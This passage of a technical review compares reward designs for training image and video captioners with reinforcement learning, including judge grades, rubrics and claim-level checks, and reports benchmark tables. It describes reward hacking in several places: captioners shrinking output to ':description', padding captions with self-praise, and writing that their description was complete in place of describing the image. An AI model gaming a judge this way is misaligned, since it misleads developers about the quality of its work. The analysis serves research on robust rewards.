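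With UnifiedReward as the judge, captions became steadily shorter until the captioner wrote only ":description". With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, they filled up with text largely unrelated to the image. The team then scored both captioners with Prism's question-answering test. The last column is the average over 11 benchmarks.

| Captioner | ChartQA | ChartQAPro | InfoVQA | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
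| Untrained | 65.6 | 27.1 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 39.9 |
| UnifiedReward as judge | 54.9 | 25.1 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 71.4 | 34.2 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 42.5 |

Xing and colleagues trace the first result to UnifiedReward's training data. It included many captions from text-to-image datasets, which are typically short and name only the main objects, so the model learned to score short captions higher. GRPO then rewarded the shortest captions in each group, and the captions kept shrinking until the captioner produced outputs that no human caption writer would. The figure of 38.4 probably comes from a checkpoint before the final collapse, because the run's published sample caption is a full paragraph, and a captioner that wrote only ":description" could hardly support 54.9% on ChartQA, which asks about values and labels in charts.

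Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the opposite bias, toward verbose captions. In the published sample, the captioner describes a bar chart of opinion-poll results under ten headings, including one on possible implications, and then adds two long paragraphs praising its own description as factual, insightful and easy for another model to use. It also gives 51% as the figure for respondents aged 50 to 64, where the chart shows 92%.

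The average still rose to 42.5, mostly because of gains on three benchmarks. Added up over the 11 benchmarks, the scores rose by 29 points, and 22 of those came from ChartQA, ChartQAPro and InfoVQA, which test charts and infographics. A judge that gives long captions higher scores also rewards copying out more labels and numbers, which questions about charts require. The language model that answers the questions can skip the self-praise, so Prism barely penalises it. The captions became worse to read but more useful for answering questions, and Prism measures only that usefulness.

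Neither run tested its judge directly, for example on pairs of captions that differ only in length, so the explanation that the judges were biased is partly inferred from what the captioners did. Still, nearly identical instructions produced opposite results, so the preference for short or long captions must have come from the judges. Asking for comprehensive, accurate captions didn't override it.

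### Fewer hallucinations and more omissions

Both of those judges were small. The whole-caption runs in *ClaimDiff-RL* used Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model, and a more careful prompt. The prompt told the judge not to reward length or flowery style for its own sake, to penalise vague wording where the image was clear, and to penalise hallucination more than omission. In one run the judge received only the image and the caption. In the other it also received a reference caption written by Gemini, which the prompt described as possibly incomplete or wrong. Both runs started from the captioner the team had fine-tuned on Gemini's captions.

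The team tested the captioners on a diagnostic set it built from 160 public benchmark images, each with a human-written caption. Gemini 3 Pro compares a new caption with the human one and lists contradictions, extra claims, and missing facts. It then checks each contradiction and extra claim against the image and counts only those that the image contradicts as hallucinations. Missing facts count as omissions. The results are average counts per image, not adjusted for caption length.

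If the eight facts about the shop front were the human caption, caption B would have two hallucinations and no missing facts, because its wrong number of loaves counts as a contradiction. Captions A and C would each have no hallucinations and five missing facts. Caption C's remarks about saddles and mortar would not lower its score.

In both runs, hallucinations fell quickly but missing facts rose, even though the prompt used on the diagnostic set asked every captioner for 200 to 300 words. The training reward climbed fast while captions became much shorter, most of all in the run without a reference.

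Scores also fell on another benchmark, CAPability. Its F1 scores measure how correctly and how fully captions describe particular aspects of an image, with one score for each aspect. The average below covers nine aspects, four of which appear in the table.

| Aspect | Before reinforcement learning | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 69.5 | 67.9 | 65.8 |
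| Number of objects | 44.1 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Object category | 81.2 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Text in the image | 95.4 | 93.8 | 91.5 |
| Camera angle | 63.8 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

The largest drop was in counting. Numbers are easy to get wrong and easy to leave out, so they are an obvious detail for a cautious captioner to drop. For every reward, the team used the checkpoint from step 200, fairly early in training, because further training made results worse.

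A simple calculation shows why a judge that never rewards brevity can still produce short captions. Suppose the judge deducts $h$ points for a false claim and $m$ points for an important fact that the caption leaves out. The captioner thinks there are three loaves in the basket and is right with probability $p$. Stating the number costs $(1-p)h$ on average, and leaving it out costs $m$, so the number is worth including only if

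$$p > 1 - \frac{m}{h}$$

If a judge deducts, for example, 2 points for a false claim and 0.5 for an omission, the captioner scores best by leaving out any detail it has less than a 75% chance of getting right. If the judge notices only half of all omissions, the average deduction for an omission falls to 0.25 and the threshold rises to 87.5%. GRPO favours captions that fit this strategy, even though the captioner doesn't calculate the threshold.

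Judges seem to overlook omissions when they have no reference. The team had Gemini check captions from a captioner trained with a claim-based reward for missing facts and hallucinations, with and without human captions as references. Without the references, Gemini found 0.44 missing facts per image instead of 0.80, and 0.97 hallucinations instead of 1.52. This fits the larger loss of detail in the run without a reference. To notice an omission, the judge must first come up with the missing fact, whereas a false claim is already in the caption.

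The developers had asked for part of this shift, since their prompt ranked hallucination as the worse fault. A developer who cares mainly about false claims might accept the result. But the prompt also listed coverage as a criterion, and the drop in F1 suggests that the captioners lost more than they gained. A single score does not show this trade-off, and the training reward kept rising throughout. The form of the reward made a difference, because captions shortened much less when the same starting captioner was trained on the same images with the same judge but with a reward built from individual claims.

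One limit of the diagnostic set is that Gemini supplied both the training reward and the diagnosis. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them, but they reviewed only problems that Gemini had reported, so their check gives little evidence about errors it missed. Counts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correlated moderately with Gemini's for hallucinations per caption (a rank correlation of 0.54) and less for missing facts (0.33). But the main finding doesn't depend on small differences in these counts, because caption length is measured directly and the CAPability results also support it.

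### Rubrics written for each image

One way to keep a judge from overlooking omissions is to tell it which facts to look for. *RubiCap* does this with a separate rubric for every training image, in four steps:

1. Five vision-language models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba each caption the image, and so does the untrained captioner.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the image and picks out what at least three of the five captions agree on.
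3. For each agreed point that the captioner missed or got wrong, Gemini writes a criterion that a caption either meets or fails, with a weight of 3 for a critical failure, 2 for an important gap and 1 for a minor one.
4. During training, a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, checks every sampled caption against each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the caption meets divided by the total weight.

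Suppose the untrained captioner had written caption A for the shop front. The rubric might give 2 points each for reading the sign as "BAKERY", mentioning the cat and mentioning bread in the basket, and 1 point for noting the wet pavement. Caption B meets all four criteria and earns 7/7, while captions A and C earn 0. Padding earns no points, because the rubric rewards only the facts that the untrained captioner left out.

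But caption B earns full marks despite making two false claims, because no criterion covers people or the number of loaves. The judge's instructions allow it to fail a caption for invented details, but it can't see the photograph, so it can't detect that the man is invented. A rubric can include a criterion against a hallucination if the untrained captioner already made that error. But Gemini writes each rubric once, before training, so it can't add criteria for hallucinations that appear later. Writing the rubrics only once keeps the method cheap. The captions and rubrics for 50,000 images cost about $628, or 1.3 cents per image.

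The team compared rubrics with two ordinary judges, both of which used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to score captions from 0 to 10. Direct-Likert received only the image and the caption, while Reference-Likert also received a reference caption. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, following CapArena's instructions, preferred each captioner's output after training to its output before training, so 50% means no change. The training images and reference captions came from PixMoCap, a dataset in which people described images aloud and a language model tidied up the transcripts.

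| Captioner | Direct-Likert | Reference-Likert | RubiCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.2% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.0% | 7.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 57.2% | 9.0% | 61.6% |

The two very low figures are a clear case of reward hacking. On most test images, these captioners stopped describing the picture and instead wrote that their description was correct, complete and detailed, and the judge rewarded this. It isn't clear why this happened only with the two smaller captioners and only with the judge that had a reference. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, by contrast, a reference reduced the damage. Its judge was much stronger, and its prompt explained how to use the reference, so a reference may help only a judge that can use it properly.

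Direct-Likert provides the best evidence for a plain whole-caption score. It beat the untrained captioner at every size without rubrics, references or other preparation. Its win rates were lower with images from DenseFusion, a dataset with captions based on GPT-4V's output, at 59.2%, 53.2% and 49.4% from the largest captioner to the smallest. Direct-Likert training on PixMoCap also lowered the 3B captioner's average on nine general vision benchmarks from 77.6 to 71.3, while RubiCap training lowered it only to 76.1.

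RubiCap's advantage over Direct-Likert on PixMoCap is between four and five points at each size. With 500 test images, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about two points, so no single comparison is conclusive, but the advantage recurs at all three sizes. The design experiments give another indication of the noise, since they list the final 3B design five times, with win rates from 66.4% to 69.0%. Two design changes lowered the win rate well below that range. It fell to 58.2% when the rubrics were based on one model's caption instead of five models' captions, and to 55.6% when four fixed criteria replaced the rubrics. The second comparison overstates the value of image-specific rubrics, though, because the fixed criteria covered clarity, conciseness, self-praise and coherence but not accuracy.

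Win rates don't separate faithfulness from coverage. To measure them separately, the team asked GPT-5.4 to rank anonymous captions from RubiCap-7B, two larger Qwen models, the untrained captioner and the human annotators. RubiCap-7B scored best for accuracy and for avoiding hallucination, and ranked first most often. It also came first when GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the judges. Claude's ranking is the most informative of these because none of the five models that influenced the rubrics came from its developer, Anthropic. A panel of recruited experts also preferred RubiCap-7B.

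Length doesn't explain the gains either. On CaptionQA with a limit of 100 words, RubiCap-7B scored 12% higher than the untrained captioner.

### Separate scores for correctness and completeness

Another intermediate form keeps the single judge but asks it for several grades. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, have a vision-language model compare the caption with a reference and use the image to settle each disagreement. If the reference mentions a cat and the caption doesn't, the judge counts an omission only if the image shows a cat. If the two give different numbers of loaves, the judge looks at the basket. It then gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, and the reward is

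$$0.05 \times \text{correctness} + 0.04 \times \text{completeness} + 0.01 \times \text{text quality}$$

The text-quality score covers fluency and conciseness, and the judge is meant to lower it when a caption contains praise of its own quality. The score has little weight, so dropping from 10 to 0 on text quality lowers the reward no more than losing two points of correctness.

For the first round of training, the references came from the untrained captioner itself, Qwen3-VL-8B. Lu and colleagues argue that weak references are good enough, and they support this with a small probability model. Suppose an image contains $N$ facts, and the reference is a random selection of $m$ of them. A caption with $c$ correct facts covers the entire reference with probability

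$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{c-i}{N-i}$$

For the shop front, with eight facts and a reference that states three, this comes to 0.63 for caption B, which has seven facts right, and 0.02 for caption A, which has three. In the same model, an error can be caught only if the reference states the fact that the caption gets wrong. The chance of catching the third loaf is therefore 3/8, and it would be 6/8 with a reference that stated six facts. A longer reference gives a stronger signal, but the ideal caption has every fact and no errors, whatever the reference's length.

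The argument depends on assumptions that real captions break. References from one captioner are not random selections, because a model that never counts loaves will leave the number out every time. The invented man is a bigger problem because no fact in the photograph corresponds to him. A reference that mentions no people doesn't contradict him, so the comparison has nothing to check him against. The diagnostic set in *ClaimDiff-RL* avoids this gap by also checking extra claims against the image.

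Lu and colleagues then retrained the captioner with parts of the reward removed. They measured the results on the benchmarks CapMAS, which scores coverage and factuality separately, and DecapBench, the test set for DCScore.

| Training reward | CapMAS coverage | CapMAS factuality | DecapBench precision | DecapBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 71.3 | 76.3 | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| Full reward | 74.0 | 81.5 | 87.8 | 58.8 |
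| No correctness score | 73.3 | 76.0 | 87.0 | 58.6 |
| No completeness score | 72.9 | 81.0 | 87.9 | 55.3 |
| No text-quality score | 74.2 | 81.0 | 87.4 | 58.6 |
| No reference caption | 70.2 | 76.3 | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| No image | 73.8 | 81.4 | 86.9 | 56.5 |

The full reward improved all four measures, so training on a judge's grades can raise faithfulness and coverage together. Removing the completeness score eliminated the gain in recall, and removing the correctness score eliminated the gain in CapMAS factuality. But removing the correctness score hardly changed DecapBench precision, so the two benchmarks give different estimates of how much that score contributed to faithfulness.

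When the reference caption was removed, precision rose above that of the untrained captioner, but recall and coverage fell below it. *ClaimDiff-RL* reported the same pattern with a different captioner and different benchmarks. Even with an explicit score for completeness, a judge that had only the image to check against let the captioner leave things out. Removing the image instead did less harm, so most of the benefit came from comparing the generated caption with the reference.

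In a second round, Lu and colleagues had the trained captioner write new references and trained again from the original model. CapMAS factuality rose to 86.4 and recall to 60.9, but precision fell to 86.4. They then compared this captioner, VCap, with four leading models on 500 images. A judge listed possible omissions and false claims in each caption, and people confirmed or rejected them. VCap had the fewest confirmed omissions (4,137, against 4,289 for the next best, Seed 2.0 Pro) and the second-fewest false claims (494, against 442 for Seed).

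Its captions averaged 1,511 words, about three times as long as Seed's and four times as long as GPT-5.4's. Longer captions have more room to cover what other captions mention, and this test did not penalize padding. The low number of false claims is more impressive, since longer captions have more chances for error. The reward was a weaker guide to single captions. When it ranked two models' captions of the same image, it agreed with the human ranking 61.1% of the time, counting ties as agreement, compared with 50% for guessing.

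## Rewards built from checks on single claims

VCap's judge grades correctness and completeness separately, but each grade is still an overall judgment of a long text. A claim-level reward replaces that judgment with many small questions, such as whether there is a man in the photograph, whether the basket holds three loaves, and whether the caption mentions the cat. The training code calculates the score from the answers.

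The argument for these rewards has four premises:

1. A caption splits into claims without important loss.
2. One claim is easier to judge than a whole caption.
3. The verdicts on the claims add up to the quality of the caption.
4. Raising the total teaches the captioner to ground its statements better in the image.

Splitting a photograph's caption into claims loses little information. The nine claims in caption B carry nearly everything a reader learns from it. Splitting a video caption can lose more, because a list of actions doesn't show their order unless the splitting model records it as a separate claim. Whether the combined verdicts reflect a caption's quality depends on how the formula treats trivial and important claims. A captioner can exploit weaknesses in either the splitting or the formula, for example by padding its captions with trivial claims.

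Experiments can test the other two premises. If they hold, verdicts on single claims should be more reliable than grades for whole captions, and training on those verdicts should reduce false statements without simply making captions less detailed.

### How reliable a single verdict is

A judge that grades a whole caption has to find its claims, check each one, identify what is missing and weigh the results to produce a single score. A verifier checks one claim at a time, which also leaves less room for bias towards length or polish, since a short claim has little of either.

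Human ratings from *Painting with Words*, which introduced DCScore, partly support this. Ye and colleagues tested three metrics that prompt a model for an overall grade (FLEUR, GPT4-Eval and CLAIR), and these correlated with the ratings at 0.38 to 0.42. DCScore, which checks claims one by one, reached 0.66. But splitting a caption into claims is evidently not enough to match human judgment, because two other claim-based metrics did worse than the overall grades. FaithScore reached 0.19, and the scoring method of a training system called RLAIF-V reached 0.35. Both check whether statements are true but ignore what a caption leaves out, which probably explains part of the gap.

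Omissions are harder to check because the verifier needs a list of what the caption should have mentioned. Most systems take that list from a reference caption.

Single verdicts can also be wrong. A verifier that is right nine times out of ten will make four errors on average in a caption with 40 claims. If the errors are independent, they give the measured share of supported claims a standard deviation of about 0.05, about twice the 0.025 gain from replacing one false claim with a true one. Random errors like these only slow training. Systematic errors are a greater danger, such as a tendency to accept any object that would be plausible in a street scene.

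### From corrected phrases to one number

In RLHF-V, an early version of this idea that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, annotators rewrote only the hallucinated segments of a model's answer. An annotator with caption B would change "three loaves" to "two loaves" and delete the mention of the man. The original and corrected versions then formed a preference pair for a variant of DPO that gives the changed segments extra weight.

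RLAIF-V (2024) replaced the annotators with open models. It splits each answer into claims, turns each claim into a yes/no question about the image, and labels the answer with fewer rejected claims as preferred. This saves a lot of human work, but the resulting preference pairs compare whole answers and no longer mark where the errors are.

Both methods look only at false statements, so a captioner could do well by saying little. FeedQuill, the training method in Ye and colleagues' paper, adds a signal for detail:

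1. The captioner writes several captions of an image.
2. A language model splits each caption into small statements.
3. Open vision-language models check every statement against the image.
4. The results become preference data, which train reward models, and the captioner then learns from those reward models through PPO.

If a caption makes $n$ claims and $k$ of them pass the check, the two signals are

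$$\text{precision} = \frac{k}{n} \qquad \text{detail} = n$$

The number of claims doesn't measure recall, because it doesn't depend on which facts the caption mentions. Captions A and C of the shop front both have a precision of 1.00, but C makes nine claims and A makes three. Caption C is the best of the three captions on precision and number of claims, although it mentions no more of the eight important facts than A does.

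FeedQuill reduced hallucinations on the mmHal-V benchmark by 40.5% in relative terms. But during the PPO stage, the reward models only predict how checks of the captioner's claims would turn out, and nobody runs those checks. The captioner can exploit errors in these predictions, as with any reward model.

More recent systems check the claims in every sampled caption during training, and most use GRPO. They check claims more directly than earlier systems did, but they assign credit no more precisely than RLAIF-V, because they still combine all the verdicts into one score for the whole caption. RLHF-V's annotators would mark "three" and "a man looks on" as the errors in caption B. A claim-level reward lowers caption B's score for those two errors, but GRPO applies that score to the seven true claims as well.

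### Half credit for details outside the reference

CuRe, short for Claim-Level Rubric Rewards, applies live checks to video. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, first fine-tuned a captioner, Qwen3-VL-30B, on 78,144 captions by Gemini 3 Pro. They then trained it with GRPO on 8,000 videos, sampling eight captions for each. Gemini also wrote a reference caption for every training video and split it into claims. Scoring one sampled caption takes four steps:

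1. Splitting: a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, splits the caption into claims and puts each in one of ten categories, such as actions, attributes or visible text.
2. Verifying: the same model watches the video and labels each claim as supported, conflicting or uncertain. Its prompt tells it to choose "uncertain" when in doubt, and only supported claims earn credit.
3. Matching: the model pairs supported claims with reference claims in the same category that state the same fact. Each claim can belong to only one pair.
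4. Scoring: the code calculates precision and recall for each category and combines them.

Suppose a caption makes $n$ claims, of which the video supports $s$, and $m$ of the supported claims match one of the reference's $n^*$ claims. Plain precision would be $s/n$ and plain recall $m/n^*$. CuRe changes both:

$$p = \frac{m + 0.5\,(s-m)}{n} \qquad r = \frac{m + 0.5\,u}{n^* + 0.5\,u} \qquad u = \min(s-m,\; n^*-m)$$

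$$R = 0.7\,p + 0.3\,r$$

A true claim that is missing from the reference earns half credit. In the recall formula, the number of these claims that count is capped at the number of reference claims the caption missed.

For example, a caption might make 10 claims, of which 8 are supported and 5 match claims in a reference that has 8. If all the claims fall in one category, precision is (5 + 1.5)/10 = 0.65. There are three true extras and three unrecovered reference claims, so $u$ is 3 and recall is 6.5/9.5 = 0.684. The reward is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.684 = 0.660. CuRe also subtracts a length penalty when a caption makes more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference, but the ratio here is 1.25, so no penalty applies.

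Adding an eleventh claim to this caption changes the reward as follows:

| Added claim | Precision | Recall | Reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, matches the reference | 0.682 | 0.778 | 0.711 | +0.050 |
| True, absent from the reference | 0.636 | 0.684 | 0.651 | −0.010 |
| False | 0.591 | 0.684 | 0.619 | −0.041 |

In the middle row, adding a true detail that is missing from the reference lowers the reward slightly, because the detail earns only half credit, below the caption's current average of 0.65, and extra details already contribute the maximum to recall. This discourages trivia, but it also penalises a captioner for noticing something important that Gemini missed.

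How CuRe combines its categories affects how well its score reflects caption quality. It takes a weighted average over categories, with a weight of 1.8 for actions, 1.0 for attributes and 0.8 for visible text. If a caption makes ten attribute claims, all true and all in the reference, and one false action claim, precision is 1.0 for attributes and 0 for actions. The average is then 1.0/2.8, or 0.36, although ten of the eleven claims are true. A single claim in one category can therefore outweigh many in another, regardless of its importance in the video. The team gave actions extra weight because dense video captions tend to describe them in too little detail. It chose the weights from its knowledge of the field, not through a systematic search.

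The published settings give the verifier at most 128 frames of a video and the captioner up to 256. In a long video, the verifier may therefore label a true claim as uncertain because none of its frames show the relevant moment.

### Counting differences from a reference

*ClaimDiff-RL* gives Gemini 3 Pro the image, the captioner's text and a reference caption. Gemini lists the points on which the two captions differ, rather than every claim in each. It then checks both sides of each difference against the image, and may find that one caption is right, both are right, or both are wrong.

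Each error gets a severity level: 3 for a false claim, 2 for a missing or incomplete fact, and 1 for a lapse of style or tone. The default penalties for the three levels are 1.6, 1.25 and 1. With $D$ as the number of differences, $E_c$ as the captioner's total penalty and $E_r$ as the reference's, the framework offers two rewards:

$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_c - E_r}{1.6\,D} \qquad R_{\text{actor-only}} = 1 - \frac{E_c}{1.6\,D}$$

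("Actor" is the paper's word for the captioner.) Suppose the reference for the shop front reads: "A red bicycle leans against a brick wall under a sign that reads BAKERS. The basket on its handlebars holds two loaves of bread, and a cat sits underneath." Comparing caption B with it gives four differences:

| Difference | Caption B | Reference | Penalty for B | Penalty for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
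| Number of loaves | Three, false | Two, true | 1.6 | 0 |
| Man | Invented | Not mentioned | 1.6 | 0 |
| Wet pavement | Mentioned | Left out | 0 | 1.25 |
| Sign | BAKERY, true | BAKERS, false | 0 | 1.6 |
| Total | | | 3.2 | 2.85 |

The relative reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35/6.4 = 0.47, so caption B scores slightly worse than the reference. The actor-only reward is 1 − 3.2/6.4 = 0.50. If the captioner left out the man and wrote "bread" without a number, three differences would remain, and the caption's total penalty would be 1.25, for the missing number. The relative reward would rise to 0.67 and the actor-only reward to 0.74. If the captioner mentioned two loaves and left out the man, the rewards would be 0.95 and 1.00.

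The two rewards treat captions without errors differently. If Gemini finds at least one difference to check, such a caption earns the maximum actor-only reward of 1, but its relative reward exceeds 0.5 only if the reference contains errors or leaves something out. Under the relative reward, the captioner therefore usually gains by adding true details that the reference lacks. If Gemini finds no differences, both rewards take a fixed neutral value, so a caption can't earn the maximum reward by giving Gemini nothing to compare.

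Checking only the differences between captions saves work, since claims that both captions share need no verdict, but it misses errors that both captions make. If both had mentioned three loaves, that claim would not have been checked. This is a realistic risk here because Gemini wrote both the reference captions and the captions on which the team had fine-tuned the captioner, so Gemini and the captioner may well make the same mistakes.

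### Combining scores for truth, coverage and language

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, calculate three rewards for each caption:

- Precision is the share of claims that are correct and also refer to something a person could point to in the image. The second condition is there to exclude commentary such as remarks on the picture's mood.
- Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the caption mentions or implies.
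- The linguistic score is the average of a language model's grades for clarity, fluency and coherence. It drops to zero if the caption's length is too far from the reference's.

Ordinary GRPO would add the three rewards and then normalise the sum within each group. The captions of the shop front show the problem with this, even with precision and recall alone:

| Caption | Precision | Recall | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Precision advantage | Recall advantage | Total of the two |
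|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.38 | −0.71 | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.65 | +1.41 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.38 | −0.71 | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |

Recall varies more than precision in this group, so it decides the sum. Caption B wins, and its two false claims become more likely. Separate normalisation puts both rewards on the same scale:

$$A = w_p\,\frac{R_p-\mu_p}{\sigma_p} + w_r\,\frac{R_r-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} + w_l\,\frac{R_l-\mu_l}{\sigma_l}$$

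The subscripts stand for precision, recall and the linguistic score, and the weights $w$ set the importance of each. For each score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. With equal weights, precision and recall cancel out exactly in this example, so the captions' totals differ only because of their linguistic scores. The training code then normalises the totals again over the whole batch.

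Separate normalisation magnifies the noise in the linguistic score when all captions in a group are about equally fluent. In the team's experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it still worked much better than summing the rewards before normalising. DCScore rose from 43.3 before training to 52.0 with separate normalisation, but summing first lowered it to 38.0 and shortened captions from 131 words to 96. Both versions weighted the three rewards equally, so better weights might have recovered some of the score lost by summing first.

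Removing one reward at a time gives some idea of what each contributes. Without the precision reward, DCScore fell to 41.2, below the untrained captioner's score. Without the recall reward, it stayed at 51.8, although captions were about 50 words shorter than with all three rewards. The length condition on the linguistic score may have discouraged very short captions even without the recall reward. Without the linguistic score, DCScore rose to 53.4, but captions grew to 375 words and did much worse in CapArena's pairwise comparisons.

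In *BalCapRL*, the quality of the references mattered more than having a recall reward. When older references by GPT-4V replaced those written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, DCScore was only 46.8, compared with 51.8 without any recall reward. This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues' argument that weak references are good enough, but the two systems use references differently. VCap's judge uses the image to settle disagreements between caption and reference, while *BalCapRL*'s recall reward favors captions that reproduce whatever the reference states. The reference also sets the permitted caption length, so the older references may have changed that limit too.

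*BalCapRL* also compares its method, which uses a judge directly, with FeedQuill, which needs two trained reward models. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a DCScore of 23.0 before training, 34.5 after training with FeedQuill, and 36.6 after training with *BalCapRL*. The gap between the two methods is small, and they also differ in many other ways.

A simpler solution is to put truth and coverage into a single fraction. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, a set of NVIDIA models for labelling robot data, train a captioner that describes each action in a video as a short instruction. An example is "insert the red flowers into the blue vase with the right hand". The reward is

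$$r = \frac{2M}{R + M + F}$$

where $R$ is the total weight of the required details that the video supports, $M$ is the weight of those the caption covers, and $F$ is a penalty for factual errors. If $F$ equals the weight of the false content, this is the F1 score for precision $M/(M+F)$ and recall $M/R$. Suppose an instruction needs four details of equal weight: the action, the object, the hand and the place. Getting three right and omitting the hand earns 6/7, or 0.86. Naming the wrong hand, with a penalty of 1, earns 6/8, or 0.75.

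Leng and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by its standard deviation, so small reward differences between captions stay small. Their benchmarks compare complete systems with different visual inputs, so the results can't show how much this reward contributed.

### What changed in the captions

The best way to test whether rewarding higher totals improves grounding is to train the same starting captioner on different rewards. Gao, Dong and colleagues did this with six versions of their video captioner and measured them on two benchmarks. DREAM-1K extracts events from a caption and a reference description, then calculates precision and recall. VCapsBench has a language model answer questions about the video from the caption alone. Its inconsistency rate is how often the caption conflicts with the correct answer, and its coverage rate is how often the caption contains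 an answer.

| Training reward | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | DREAM-1K F1 | VCapsBench inconsistency | VCapsBench coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 | 16.8 | 77.5 |
| Whole-caption score | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 15.7 | 77.3 |
| Plain claim precision and recall | 42.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 | 16.6 | 78.0 |
| CuRe precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 15.1 | 77.8 |
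| CuRe recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 16.3 | 78.5 |
| Full CuRe | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 | 13.8 | 78.6 |

Full CuRe raised event precision by nearly 17 points and lowered event recall by 2.5. A captioner can raise precision by mentioning fewer events, but a rough calculation suggests that CuRe mostly removed wrong ones. Before reinforcement learning, the captioner recovered about 39 of every 100 events in the reference descriptions. At a precision of 31.4%, it must have listed about 124 events, 85 of them wrong. The CuRe captioner recovered 36 and listed about 75, 39 of them wrong. These figures assume that each recovered event corresponds to one event in the caption. Wrong events fell by more than half and correct ones by only 6%. If the captioner had dropped events at random, recall would have fallen to about 24%.

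So the captioner became better at leaving out unreliable statements, but it didn't recover more of what happened. DREAM-1K also counts a true event as wrong if it is missing from the reference, so some of the gain may come from learning what reference writers consider worth mentioning, which CuRe rewards directly. The fall in VCapsBench's inconsistency rate from 16.8 to 13.8 is better evidence that false statements became rarer. Coverage on that benchmark rose slightly, so the small loss of events doesn't seem to reflect a general loss of content.

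The evidence that claim checks beat whole-caption scores is weaker than the last row suggests. Besides checking claims, full CuRe differs from the whole-caption run by giving half credit for details outside the reference, and it is the only version listed with the length penalty. The run rewarded only on plain claim precision and recall is a cleaner comparison. It beat the whole-caption run by 5.5 points on event precision and 1.4 points on F1, but scored 2.4 points lower on recall and had a slightly higher inconsistency rate. Checking claims alone brought a modest and mixed gain in this experiment, and much of CuRe's advantage came from the additions. Each row is also a single training run, because the cost of calling the large verifier limited the number of runs.

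*ClaimDiff-RL* provides a closer test of whether single claims are easier to judge. Its whole-caption and claim-based runs differed only in the reward. In three of its four runs the judge also saw a reference caption, so between those the main difference was what the team asked the judge to do. These are the F1 scores on CAPability:

| Aspect | Before reinforcement learning | Whole-caption score with reference | Relative claim reward | Actor-only claim reward |
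|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine aspects | 69.5 | 67.9 | 71.5 | 69.3 |
| Number of objects | 44.1 | 37.0 | 49.8 | 45.6 |
| Spatial relations | 57.9 | 57.2 | 64.2 | 59.0 |
| Scene | 79.0 | 78.3 | 81.1 | 79.3 |
| Text in the image | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 93.0 |
| Style | 88.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 86.0 |

Training on Gemini's judgments of single differences worked better than training on its overall grades. The gap is widest for counting, where the relative reward raised the score by 5.7 points and the whole-caption score lowered it by 7.1. Counting is a good test of grounding because a caption's style doesn't affect whether its numbers are correct. The team kept the captioner's vision component fixed during training, so the gain must come from how the rest of the model used the visual information it already received.

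The captioner scored higher than Gemini on counting (49.8 against 48.5), spatial relations and scenes, although Gemini had written the captioner's training captions and references. Imitation alone would be unlikely to produce this. The relative reward makes it possible because Gemini also checks its own reference against the image, and the captioner earns reward whenever it is right and the reference is wrong. Gemini still had the higher average across all nine aspects, at 75.7.

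The actor-only reward left the average score almost unchanged and lowered the text and style scores. It steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in missing facts. The relative reward produced the longest captions and kept missing facts low. These runs support the premise about grounding, but a captioner's gains depend on the formula that turns verdicts into a reward.

### The price of a false claim

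Every claim-level formula sets the relative weight of false and missing claims, even if its designers didn't choose that weight deliberately. The weight determines how confident a captioner should be before it states a detail.

In the CuRe example above, a correct claim that matches the reference adds 0.050 to the reward, and a false one subtracts 0.041. Stating a detail from the reference raises the expected reward if the captioner has more than a 45% chance of being right. The threshold would be 65%, the caption's current precision, with the precision formula alone, and it would be zero with the recall formula alone because false claims would not lower that reward. In the FLORA example, the threshold is about 43%.

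In CuRe's results, event recall was highest with the recall-only reward (39.9), followed by the full reward (36.3) and the precision-only reward (34.6). Event precision was higher with the full reward (48.2) than with the precision-only reward (43.1), which used a higher threshold. The length penalty in the full reward could explain this, since limited space encourages a captioner to drop its least certain statements first. Variation between runs could also account for part of the difference. Surprisingly, training on recall alone raised precision by five points over the starting captioner, about as much as the whole-caption score did. CuRe's recall only counts claims that the verifier has accepted, so even this version rewards correct details.

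*ClaimDiff-RL* directly varied the ratio of the omission penalty to the false-claim penalty by training with three sets of severity penalties. For a fact that the reference states, the confidence threshold is again one minus this ratio. All three runs used the relative reward without the framework's separate penalty for hedging. The table gives average counts per image on the 160-image diagnostic set.

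| Penalties for style, omission and false claim | Confidence threshold | Hallucinations | Missing facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 | 2.67 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 (default) | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 | 2.36 |
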